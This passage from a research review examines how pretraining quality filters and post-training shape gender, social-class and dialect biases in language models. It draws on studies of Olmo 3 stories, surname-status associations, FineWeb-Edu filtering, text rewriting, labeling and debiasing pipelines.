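When the model had to choose a character's gender, each stage of post-training raised the odds of a female character further above the base model's. The last two columns show the effect of these increases on two hypothetical occupations.

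| Version | Odds of a female character, relative to the base model | 95% confidence interval | Women's share if the base model's was 50% | Women's share if the base model's was 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After instruction tuning | 2.31 | 1.72–3.11 | 70% | 20% |
| After preference training | 2.77 | 1.65–4.65 | 73% | 24% |
| After reinforcement learning | 3.14 | 2.14–4.62 | 76% | 26% |

The first increase is the largest, but it coincides with a change of prompt. The base model continued the opening of a story, while the later versions followed an instruction to write one. Thaler and colleagues had the same problem with the older OLMo 7B, because they gave the base model unfinished statements and the tuned versions questions. Some of the apparent effect of training in both studies could therefore come from the wording of the prompts. The three tuned versions of Olmo 3 received the same prompts,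 but the confidence intervals are too wide to show whether the odds kept rising after instruction tuning.

The prompts also included an instruction to fill in missing details, with gender as an example. Someone who just wants a story about a carpenter would rarely include that instruction, and a model tuned to avoid stereotypes might react to the mention of gender.

In most jobs, the base model's share of women already exceeded the share in U.S. labor statistics, and the gap widened at each stage. Some comparisons are loose. For example, the researchers matched "entrepreneur" to a census category for miscellaneous managers.

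The odds that a character was female were twice as high for workers with a university education as for those without one. In this respect, the model associated women with higher status, contrary to the usual worry that models associate women with low-status work.

### Shifting a default without erasing it

Post-training can change how many women a model writes about without changing which jobs it associates with them. If it multiplies the odds of a female character by the same number for every occupation, the ratio of those odds between any two occupations stays the same. Across the four versions of Olmo 3, the odds of a female character were more than 1,000 times as high for a secretary as for a carpenter.

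That figure can't show whether the association weakened during post-training, because the regression behind it assumes that each stage has the same effect on every occupation. But the researchers also plotted women's share for each occupation and version, and the male-dominated jobs were the least likely to have female characters in every version.

The filter's effect can persist if post-training shifts the base model's default instead of erasing it. Suppose a base model trained on unfiltered text makes 40% of its doctors women, and one trained on filtered text makes 30% of them women. If post-training multiplies the odds by 3.14 in both, the shares become 68% and 57%. Both assistants write mostly about female doctors, but the filter's effect is still about 10 points. If post-training instead taught both models to make half of all doctors women, the effect would disappear.

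Post-training may matter more than filtering for how often a model writes about women overall. The largest shift toward women in Stranisci and Hardmeier's audit of filters was about 21%, while post-training more than tripled the odds of a female character in Olmo 3. But these are different measures, and a small change in data can accompany a large change in output, as OpenAI found with its pictures of CEOs. If a filter removed text about women, the assistant could still write about them more often than the population figures would suggest. A filter that favored women could add to the increase from post-training.

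### Stories with the gender stated

An assistant can also treat men and women differently when a user specifies the gender. Gadhia and colleagues found that the base model's stories about women were slightly more varied in content than its stories about men, by 0.23 standard deviations. Instruction tuning reversed the gap by making stories about men much more varied while changing those about women little. Stories about men were then more varied by about 0.5 standard deviations, and the gap stayed near that size through the later training stages. Less variety can be a sign of stereotyping if a model keeps reusing the same few plots.

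A regard classifier scored how favorably the stories presented their characters. Occupation and education affected these scores more than gender did. Compared with stories about artists, stories about teachers scored 1.20 standard deviations higher and stories about mechanics scored 0.95 lower. University education raised the score by 0.54, while the gap between women and men in the base model was 0.20.

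The pattern looks like a class bias, but the scores don't consistently follow occupational prestige. For example, gardeners scored about as high as engineers. The occupation and education scores also combine results from the base model and the tuned versions, so they don't show how much of the pattern came from post-training.

### Associations and decisions

A model can associate a name with wealth without favoring people who have that name. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested this on eight finished assistants, comparing 10 Chilean surnames often found among Santiago's elite with 10 common ones and 10 rare ones.

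As a test of association, each assistant divided 100 probability points among possible universities or types of school for a person with a given surname. Seven of the eight gave the high-status options significantly more points for elite surnames than for common ones. The difference ranged from 6 points for GPT-5.4 Nano to 62 for Gemini 3.6 Flash. All eight also gave those options more points for elite surnames than for rare ones, so unfamiliar spelling alone doesn't explain the result.

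The assistants then scored 192 invented people for university admission, jobs, research fellowships or legal aid. Each profile appeared with both an elite surname and a common one. For five assistants, the test showed that any difference was smaller than 0.1 standard deviations, the study's limit for a negligible effect. Results for the two GPT models were too imprecise to tell whether the difference was that small. Llama 4 Maverick favored elite surnames slightly, by 0.095 standard deviations.

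Assistants with stronger associations did not reliably show larger differences in their decisions. The correlation was 0.20, but with only eight assistants the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the strongest association but almost no difference in its decisions.

Stereotypes had little opportunity to affect the results of these tasks, because each profile included four kinds of relevant evidence and most prompts explained how to weigh them. Abdullah X also tried prompts without the weights and again found no reliable advantage for elite surnames, but the profiles still included the evidence. A request for a story about a worker provides no such information, so the result is weak evidence about default output.

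A similar gap appears between a model's internal activity and its answers. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, studied three small open models, two from Google's Gemma 2 family and one from Meta's Llama 3 family. They recorded each model's internal activity as it read statements from experts, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and from novices. The difference between the two averages gave them a direction, *e*. They then scored other prompts by how far the model's activity, *h*, pointed that way:

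expertise score = (*h* · *e*) / ‖*e*‖

The researchers next gave the models work-related questions from 20 occupations, adding a line in which the user mentioned a characteristic such as race, gender or income. The expertise scores differed between groups, though not always in the expected direction. The larger Gemma model gave high scores to users who called themselves low-income, Hispanic or Black. The differences generally narrowed when users stated a relevant occupation.

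The answers themselves varied less. Their reading level, calculated from sentence length and word difficulty, hardly changed with the user's race or gender, but users who said they had a high income got more complex answers in most occupations. The base models did not show this gap consistently, so it seems to come from instruction tuning. An assistant can therefore acquire a class bias that the pretraining filter did not cause. It is less clear whether this harms low-income users, since a simpler answer may be just as useful.

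Fuentes and Mueller also had the models judge 111 résumés for an IT job, changing only the names to suggest different races and genders. Hiring rates did not differ significantly between groups. Pushing the smaller Gemma model's activity toward "expert" raised its hiring rate from 50% to 75%, and pushing it the other way lowered the rate to 25%. This shows that the direction can affect decisions, but not that the much smaller natural differences between groups affect them. The paper is inconsistent about whether those differences exist in this task, since the main text reports that internal signals differed by group, while an appendix reports no significant differences in the expertise scores.

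### Social class in what assistants write

Less research covers the social class that assistants assign to people by default. Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, asked four assistants from 2024 to invent profiles of people, including their class. The prompts indicated race, gender or age directly or through a name.

The assistants had very different defaults. When the prompt was neutral about race, Command R+ made 82% of people upper-class. GPT-4o mini made nobody upper-class in its neutral profiles when prompts used names, and 82% of those people were middle-class. Results by race also varied:

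- Command R+ made 90% of people upper-class when the prompt said they were white.
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 42% of Black people upper-class, compared with 8% of Asian people. It refused all the prompts about Black men, so the first figure reflects its profiles of Black women.
- GPT-4o mini made 38% of Hispanic people and 14% of Black people lower-class.

When given names instead of stated races, Claude 3.5 Sonnet described 12% of people with Black names as lower-class, compared with 4% of those with white names. Wang and colleagues suggest that training data may portray Black people as poor. But each group had only 50 profiles, so the difference is six people versus two, which could easily be chance. The white names also probably weren't typical of white Americans, since all four assistants described most of the people with those names as Jewish (72–82%).

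GPT-4o mini's results for gender are more reliable because they come from 500 profiles of each gender. It made 29% of the men and 23% of the women lower-class. The model linked low status slightly more with men, as with education in Olmo 3's stories.

An assistant may also imitate the writing style of a particular social class poorly. In *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?*, Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four assistants, including GPT-5, the first 25 words of Reddit posts and YouTube captions, asked them to write the rest, and compared the completions with the originals on 94 features of style, such as word length and pronoun use.

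The assistants adapted only slightly to the writer's style, and telling them to match it made little difference. When the prompt stated the writer's class, they often exaggerated the differences between classes. All four used shorter words than real lower-class Reddit writers when told the writer was lower-class, and longer words than real upper-class writers when told the writer was upper-class. Mistral and Qwen also wrote shorter texts for lower-class writers, although real lower-class posts were longer on average. In a small follow-up with Google's Gemma 3, giving the model 80 words of the original brought its style somewhat closer to upper-class writers' style than to lower-class writers'.

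These comparisons are less certain because the researchers inferred class from topic. They treated people who posted about subjects such as poverty and frugality as lower class, and people who posted about hobbies such as golf and sailing as upper class. The two groups' Reddit posts were almost equally easy to read, with average U.S. grade levels of 7.0 and 7.2. The assistants therefore had only subtle differences to respond to, some of which may reflect topic instead of class.

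Filtering could contribute to this weakness, since the FineWeb-Edu model was worse at predicting Reddit posts. But post-training also teaches assistants a fairly uniform way of writing. Bassignana and colleagues didn't test any base models, so their results can't separate the two causes.

### Whether post-training erases bias or masks it

One position is that post-training makes bias in the base model largely irrelevant. Post-training considerably changed the number of women in Olmo 3's stories, and assistants showed little or no bias by surname, race or gender when they judged applicants. The income gap that Fuentes and Mueller found also suggests that some biases originate in post-training. On this view, developers should focus on the finished assistant, whose behavior they can test and correct without repeating pretraining.

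The other position is that post-training mostly masks associations, which return when a model writes freely. Abdullah X's results show such masking in GPT-5.4 Mini, which strongly linked elite surnames with prestigious schools when the prompt required an answer but always declined to guess when it was allowed to. Thaler and colleagues and Gadhia and colleagues both found that tuned models still linked gender and occupation in conventional ways when writing stories, which require them to invent missing details.

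Yahia and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for masking. Overall scores on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet changed little during OLMo 2's post-training. The researchers disrupted how small models processed the word for a group, which weakened their preference for stereotyped sentences. They then restored parts of the models' normal internal activity to see what brought the preference back. Activity copied from the base model restored the preference in the tuned model about as well as the tuned model's own activity did, and vice versa. The tuned models therefore seem to have kept much the same internal associations.

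Post-training did not consistently weaken these preferences. For stereotypes about professions, it strengthened the average preference by 14% in OLMo 2 and 10% in Qwen2.5 but weakened it by 9% in Llama 3.2. However, these tests compare the probabilities of two prewritten sentences, and an assistant might never write either one for a user.

*Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) offers weaker support. It reports that the neurons most involved in Olmo 3's biased answers stayed in similar places across eight points during post-training. The comparison doesn't include the base model, so it can't show that these patterns came from pretraining. A stable location also doesn't show whether the bias became stronger or weaker.

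An assistant can also get a low bias score even if post-training hasn't erased the bias. BBQ, a common multiple-choice test, checks whether a model relies on stereotypes to answer questions about people. Yahia and colleagues found that the two smaller OLMo 2 models strongly preferred particular answer letters, even after post-training. Because the stereotyped answers are spread evenly across the letters, this preference can bring the bias score close to zero.

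The evidence for masking is stronger for associations than for how often women appear. If a filter mainly changed that frequency, post-training could easily outweigh its effect. If it changed which jobs the text associates with women, the effect would be more likely to survive, and would probably show up more in stories than in decisions based on detailed evidence. But the associations known to survive are very common ones, such as the link between women and secretarial work. A filter might change such a link only slightly, and the link's survival doesn't show that a slight change to it would survive.

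## What filtering gains, and how to keep the gains without losing groups

Developers filter for quality mainly because it raises test scores, and some of the gains are large. Penedo and colleagues compared 1.71-billion-parameter models, each trained on 350 billion tokens. FineWeb-Edu's filter raised scores from 33% to 37% on MMLU, an exam-style test of dozens of school and professional subjects, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions. Most questions on both tests have four options, so guessing would give about 25%, and the MMLU score rose from about 8 points above chance to about 12.

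Filtering also reduces the compute needed for training. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while one trained on Matrix, the next-best open corpus on this test, needed about 300 billion.

### What the tests reward

MMLU and ARC test the kind of knowledge found in textbooks, and FineWeb-Edu's classifier selects pages that would be useful in a classroom, so it makes sense that filtering with it improves scores on both. Neither test measures whether a model can interpret AAL, describe how hotel cleaners work, or avoid treating nurses as women by default. Penedo and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation covers only academic tests of models without post-training.

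The results of filtering are less favorable on tests of everyday knowledge. Wettig and colleagues, who sorted web pages into 24 topics and 24 page types, also trained 1-billion-parameter models on 29 billion tokens selected by different methods. The table compares random selection from a cleaned corpus with selection by FineWeb-Edu's classifier.

| Test | What it covers | Random selection | FineWeb-Edu's classifier |
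|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, easier questions | School science | 62.2% | 71.9% |
| ARC, harder questions | School science | 34.0% | 42.3% |
| MMLU | School and professional subjects | 30.3% | 34.3% |
| HellaSwag | What happens next in an everyday scene | 57.5% | 56.0% |
| PIQA | How to do practical tasks | 71.3% | 69.9% |
| Social IQa | How people act and react | 49.9% | 47.9% |
| Average of nine tests | | 51.6% | 54.2% |

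The three losses are small, and scores on two other common-sense tests rose slightly. Still, a filter that makes a model better at science questions can make it a little worse at practical and social ones.

The same researchers looked for the mix of topics that would most improve scores on each test. For MMLU, the best mix had much more science, along with more history and health. For HellaSwag, it had more tutorials and more text about home, hobbies, fashion and beauty. FineWeb-Edu's classifier removes most text about fashion and beauty. Text that looks worthless on a test like MMLU can therefore be valuable on one like HellaSwag, and developers mostly choose filters using tests like MMLU.

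### How much to discard

Penedo and colleagues tried several cutoffs for their 0-to-5 educational score and chose 3 because it best balanced performance on knowledge tests with performance on others such as HellaSwag. Different tests could have led them to choose a different cutoff, and so to keep different pages in the corpus.

Stricter filtering doesn't always help, even on the usual tests. In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, Gao (2021) used a classifier like GPT-3's to make six training sets, discarding between 41% and 93% of Common Crawl pages. Every set contained 40 gigabytes of text, so stricter filtering didn't mean less training data. He trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on each set and tested it on 13 tasks. As filtering became stricter, average accuracy rose and then fell, and a less strictly filtered model beat the most strictly filtered one on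 almost every task.

Gao explains this by Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it. The classifier had learned to recognize pages like those linked from Reddit, which overlap only partly with good pages. A loose cutoff therefore removes mostly junk, but as the cutoff gets stricter, the filter starts to remove good text that doesn't resemble the Reddit-linked pages.

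To check this, Gao counted how many of the remaining pages resembled text from books. Their share stayed roughly the same until the filter had discarded about 60% of pages, then dropped sharply. The share resembling medical abstracts began to fall even earlier. If the classifier had only been selecting for quality, both shares should have risen. The experiment used one classifier and one model per setting, so the exact turning point may not apply elsewhere.

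Newer results suggest that developers could often keep more text with little loss in performance. In *Recycling the Web*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025) compared keeping the top 10% of pages, as ranked by DCLM's classifier, with keeping the top 20%. Their main measure averages 22 tasks on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Models trained on the top 20% scored 28.2 at 1 billion parameters and 36.3 at 3 billion, compared with 28.9 and 36.2 for models trained on the top 10%.

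Mohri and colleagues tested whether filters are necessary at all. They trained models on 670 million tokens of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of the same text, often for many passes. Given enough training, models with at least 330 million parameters predicted standard test text best when they had learned from the unfiltered sample. This wasn't because the test favored messy prose, since the test text included FineWeb-Edu. Much smaller models never did as well with the unfiltered sample as with filtered text, because a model needs spare capacity to learn from poor text without getting worse at good text.

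Filters will not become obsolete soon. For the full 240 trillion tokens in their source, Mohri and colleagues project that training on unfiltered text would beat the RefinedWeb recipe only at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly 2,000 times the largest training run they cite. This projection is a long extrapolation, since their largest sample had 10 billion tokens.

A strict filter can still help where data is scarce. In *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering*, Negoiță, Masala and Rebedea (2026) further pretrained an English-centered model on about 6 billion tokens of Romanian. The model scored better on translated versions of MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag when the text was chosen for educational value than when it was unfiltered. They acknowledge that their cutoff discarded a lot of text and that a looser one might suit larger models better.

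### Strictness and restraint

Strict filtering has benefits beyond higher test scores. Much of the web is spam, and training on it wastes computing power unless a developer has a great deal to spare. Some web text is abusive, and Longpre and colleagues found that a base model produces less hostile text when toxic material is removed from its training data. A developer who filters lightly must deal with that hostile output later.

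Meta excluded some sites with a lot of personal information from the datasets for Llama 2 but did no "additional filtering", according to its technical report, *Llama 2* (2023). Meta expected this choice to make the model more useful for tasks such as detecting hate speech, reduce the number of examples needed during safety training, and avoid the "accidental demographic erasure sometimes caused by over-scrubbing".

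The report doesn't make clear how much filtering Meta did. Soldaini and colleagues searched it for details and concluded that Meta apparently used no toxicity filter, but they found no information about quality filters. Meta may have started from datasets already filtered for quality.

Meta suggests that light filtering may have made the largest Llama 2 base model more toxic. On ToxiGen, a test of hostile text about social groups, the model produced toxic output 24.6% of the time, compared with 21.8% for the largest Llama 1. But the smallest Llama 2 did better than its predecessor, and the two generations differ in many other ways. The claim about safety training is equally hard to judge, because Meta gives no figures comparing Llama 2 with a more heavily filtered model.

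Meta didn't keep to this policy. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes filters for adult sites and for sites that Meta had ranked as harmful, followed by rules about form and a quality classifier. To train the classifier, Meta had Llama 2's chat model, whose own pretraining data was lightly filtered, judge web pages against a description of good text.

Filtering less also raises an ethical problem, because not everyone wants to be in the data. Some site owners block AI companies' crawlers, and some authors have sued over the use of their work. Ziems and colleagues point out that many people whose writing ends up in pretraining data never consented to it and may not even know. A hotel housekeeper might be glad that a filter dropped her forum post, but other housekeepers might want a model that gives informed answers about their work. Quality filters don't reliably serve either interest,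 because developers apply them without asking anyone affected.

### Choosing the best pages within each topic

A single cutoff makes a page about cleaning compete with a page about physics. The obvious alternative is to give each topic a quota and make pages compete only with others on the same topic. Wettig and colleagues tested a version of this in four steps:

1. Train 512 very small models on different mixes of topics, and another 512 on different mixes of page types.
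2. Use the results to predict which mix of topics and which mix of page types would give the best scores on MMLU and HellaSwag.
3. Multiply the two sets of shares to get a quota for each of the 576 combinations of topic and page type.
4. Fill each quota with the pages that a quality classifier scores highest.

With FineWeb-Edu's classifier, the quotas raised the average over nine tests from 54.2% to 56.2%. The HellaSwag score rose from 56.0% to 62.5%, which more than made up for the drop the classifier had caused. With DCLM's classifier, the average rose from 55.1% to 56.1%. By the usual estimates, the two searches together took more computing than training the 1-billion-parameter model, but that amount would be trivial next to the computing needed to train a large model.

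These quotas were meant to raise test scores, and they can shrink a topic as easily as protect it. A developer who cared about whose text survives filtering could instead set each topic's quota to its share of the unfiltered web, which would at least make the topic mix a deliberate choice. Negoiță and colleagues found that their Romanian classifier increased the share of text about food, while the English classifier it was modeled on decreased that share, although both used the same educational scale.

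Another of Wettig and colleagues' experiments may matter more for low-status writers. They copied the mix of topics and page types that FineWeb-Edu's classifier produces, but chose pages at random within each combination. This kept 84% of the classifier's average gain. If the result holds for larger models, most of the benefit comes from the mix of topics and page types. The classifier's preference for an encyclopedic style within a topic would then add little, and a developer could drop it. The same method kept only 35% of the gain from DCLM's classifier, which seems to depend more on picking particular pages.

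### Rewriting poor pages

A developer can have a language model improve a weak page instead of deleting it. Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct pages that had passed the usual rules, and prompted it to work out each page's purpose and then write a better version. A classifier picked the top 10% of the rewritten pages, and the researchers mixed these with the top 10% of the originals. About 82% of the added text came from pages the ordinary filter would have discarded.

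| Model size | Best original pages only | With rewritten pages added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 28.9 | 29.9 |
| 3 billion parameters | 36.2 | 37.5 |
| 7 billion parameters | 42.0 | 44.5 |

The scores are averages over the same 22 tasks. The gain at 3 billion parameters depended on the proportions, and an equal mix added only 0.2 points. Rewritten text alone did worse than good original text at both sizes tested.

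The method takes a lot of computing. For the 7-billion-parameter experiment, the 70-billion-parameter model had to process 345 billion tokens, which takes roughly eight times as much computing as training the smaller model. Writing the new versions adds to that, though a developer can reuse the results for many models.

The main drawback of rewriting low-status text is that it keeps the information but removes the writer's voice. A housekeeper's tips for turning over a room might become a tidy guide without the original's first person, jokes or dialect. The rewriting model could also add assumptions, such as calling an unnamed housekeeper "she". *RePro* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a rewriting model to stay faithful to the original page. This could reduce invented details, but a faithful summary in standard English would still not teach a model AAL.

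Rewriting experiments also give some evidence on whether an encyclopedic style is useful in itself. When Nguyen and colleagues added another team's Wikipedia-style versions of mediocre pages to the training data, the 1-billion-parameter model scored 28.5, slightly below the 28.9 without them. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that this kind of rewriting raises a page's FineWeb-Edu score, so a filter may favor a style that does little to improve the model.

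### Labeling text by quality or source

A developer could also keep the poor pages and tell the model what they are. Each page would begin with a short label, such as its web address or a quality grade, and the model would learn to predict the text that follows each label. In symbols, where *k* is the label:

p(text) = Σ P(k) × p(text | k)

Filtering removes the low grades from this sum. With labeling, the model learns every term, and a developer can ask for a "good" page by starting the prompt with that label. The labels add only a few tokens per page, but producing them takes computing time. Running FineWeb-Edu's classifier over FineWeb took 6,000 hours on high-end processors.

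There is little direct evidence that labeling pretraining text helps. Wettig and colleagues cite an earlier study in which models did better when their pretraining text came with information about its source. Experiments with junk text by Mohri and colleagues offer indirect support. When they added web pages with the words in random order, a 330-million-parameter model trained for long enough still ended up better at predicting normal text. The advantage disappeared only on the first token of a document, where the model did not yet have the information a label would provide about which kind of text it was processing.

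Labeling would probably help a model understand low-status text more than it would change what the model writes by default. Suppose the label records whether a page would have passed the filter, and the finished assistant always runs with the "good" label. A model that learned the labels perfectly would write as if it had trained only on pages that passed. It could read AAL or a cleaner's forum post better than a model trained on filtered data could, but cleaners would appear no more often in its stories. A neutral label such as "forum" or "encyclopedia" avoids marking some people's writing as bad, but the developer still has to choose which label the assistant uses by default.

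### Adding and rebalancing text

If a filter leaves too little text by or about a group, a developer can repeat what remains, give it more weight or find new sources. OpenAI used weights to correct the shift in DALL-E 2's pictures. *Ethics Whitepaper* (2024), a guide for researchers who work with language models, mentions a proposal to balance and rewrite text instead of filtering it for this reason.

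Repetition works only when enough text remains. Nguyen and colleagues limited most of their experiments to four passes over the data because earlier research had found diminishing returns beyond that. Restoring AAL's share in FineWeb-Edu to its level in FineWeb would mean repeating each document labeled AAL about 30 times, and many of those documents are probably lists of rappers' names. New text, such as transcripts of conversations, would be more useful, but it costs more to collect and requires the speakers' consent.

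Developers can also create text about a group by swapping words in existing sentences. This method, called counterfactual augmentation, turns "He is a software developer" into "She is a software developer". A program can easily do this for millions of sentences, but it can introduce errors, such as changing a real king into a queen who never existed. It also adds no text written by members of the group.

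### Auditing a filter before training

An audit can show a developer which of these remedies is needed, though it doesn't change the data. The developer runs the filter on a sample of pages, sorts the pages by group and compares the share kept from each. *Ethics Whitepaper* advises researchers to do this and to justify the design of their filters. Stranisci and Hardmeier have shown that a small team can use a public database to run such an audit for named people.

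Meta published a partial example for Llama 2. Among documents with gendered pronouns, 51% contained a form of "he" and 28% a form of "she". But among documents that mentioned gender or sex, "female" appeared in 50% and "male" in 39%, perhaps because writers tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. These counts cover only the finished corpus, so without the same counts for the raw pages, readers can't tell whether Meta's processing changed the balance.

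A useful audit would also measure retention for each combination of group and attribute, because the odds ratio depends on all four rates. With a filter that keeps 9% of pages, as FineWeb-Edu does, about 5,000 pages in each of the four categories would be enough to distinguish a 20% change in the odds ratio from chance. Labeling the pages correctly is harder than collecting enough of them. Information about writers' race or class is also sensitive, so a developer might prefer to audit a public research sample instead of inferring these traits for everyone on the web.

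### A pipeline for reducing bias in text data

Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, combined several of these methods in December 2025. Their pipeline has four parts:

1. A language model proposes words that identify each group, and a person checks them. The final gender list has 142 pairs.
2. A program counts the words and measures how far the groups are from equal shares.
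3. Two language models look for stereotypes about the groups, and the pipeline deletes sentences that score above a cutoff.
4. The pipeline swaps words in some of the remaining sentences to bring the groups closer to balance. In the more careful version, a language model checks the grammar and facts.

The pipeline was run on 50 million tokens from news, Wikipedia and pages linked from Reddit, where male words made up 72% of the gendered words. It deleted about 13,500 of the 510,000 sentences that mentioned gender and changed 80,000 more, which brought the male share down to 58%. A reviewer judged 77% of the careful version's decisions correct in a sample of 100, compared with 40% for simple swapping.

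It worked less well for age and religion. The careful version rejected most swaps, so the imbalance shrank by only 6% and 7%. Writers often use "he" or "she" in passing, but they usually mention someone's religion because it matters to the story, so swapping it usually makes no sense.

The researchers next tested whether the cleaned data made models less biased. They gave three existing models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, some further training on the data cleaned for gender, but did not pretrain any models. They also trained copies on uncleaned text from the same collection, a comparison many earlier studies left out.

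That comparison shows that much of the apparent benefit came from the extra training itself. On CrowS-Pairs, where 50% means no preference for stereotyped sentences, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 64.1% originally, 62.5% after training on the carefully cleaned data, and 60.3% after training on uncleaned data. Across four standard bias tests and all three models, training on cleaned data led to less bias than training on uncleaned data in some cases and more in others.

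A simpler test, which comes close to testing default output, gave clearer results. The models completed sentences such as "The nurse is a ..." for ten stereotypically female jobs and ten stereotypically male ones, 100 times each. The published scores measure distance from an even split. The table converts the 8-billion-parameter model's scores to the share of gendered words that were female.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Stereotypically female jobs | Stereotypically male jobs | Odds ratio |
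|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71% | 21% | 9.3 |
| Trained on uncleaned text | 60% | 20% | 6.1 |
| Trained on cleaned text, simple swaps | 85% | 64% | 3.2 |
| Trained on cleaned text, careful swaps | 74% | 47% | 3.2 |

Görge and colleagues emphasize that the cleaned data nearly removed the bias for male jobs but increased it for female ones. The cleaned data made the model mention women more for every kind of job and also weakened the link between gender and type of job; the odds ratio helps separate these two effects. Careful swaps also lowered the ratio in the two smaller models compared with uncleaned text, from 11.0 to 6.5 and from 13.1 to 10.3. The exact figures are uncertain because there was only one training run per version and only 20 jobs.

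### Amounts, associations and default output

Swapping can weaken an association because it changes the gender on a page and keeps the job, which filtering and repetition don't do. In the earlier example of 1,000 pages, the odds ratio linking women to low-status jobs was 2.25, and repeating every page about a woman would not change it. Changing a fifth of the men in each class of job to women would give 340 women and 160 men in low-status jobs, and 260 women and 240 men in high-status ones. The ratio would fall to 1.96. Keeping every original page and adding a swapped copy of each would lower it to 1.

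The other methods change an association only if they treat particular combinations differently, for example by repeating pages about female surgeons more often than pages about female cleaners.

| Method | Effect on the amount of text by or about a group | Effect on associations | Known test of a language model's default output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotas for each topic | Can restore lost topics | None, if selection within topics ignores gender | None |
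| Rewriting | Restores information but not the writer's voice | Depends on what the rewriting model adds | None |
| Labeling | Keeps everything in training | As with filtering, if the assistant always uses the "good" label | None |
| Repeating or adding text | Increases it | None, unless the developer targets combinations | None (OpenAI tested weights on images) |
| Swapping words | Increases mentions, but not text by the group | Weakens them | Sentence completions, after further training only |

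A developer who mainly worries about losing cleaners' writing or AAL would therefore need different methods from one who worries that the model will associate cleaning with women and surgery with men. Topic quotas look like the best option for keeping cleaners' writing, because they also raised test scores. But they can't restore AAL, because AAL is a dialect rather than a topic.

The evidence on the second problem comes from further training of already pretrained base models on fewer than 20 million tokens of cleaned text. Görge and colleagues suspect that so little text can't undo what a model learned from trillions of tokens, and they recommend starting to reduce bias during pretraining. Nobody appears to have tested whether swapping words during pretraining would change the stories a finished assistant writes.
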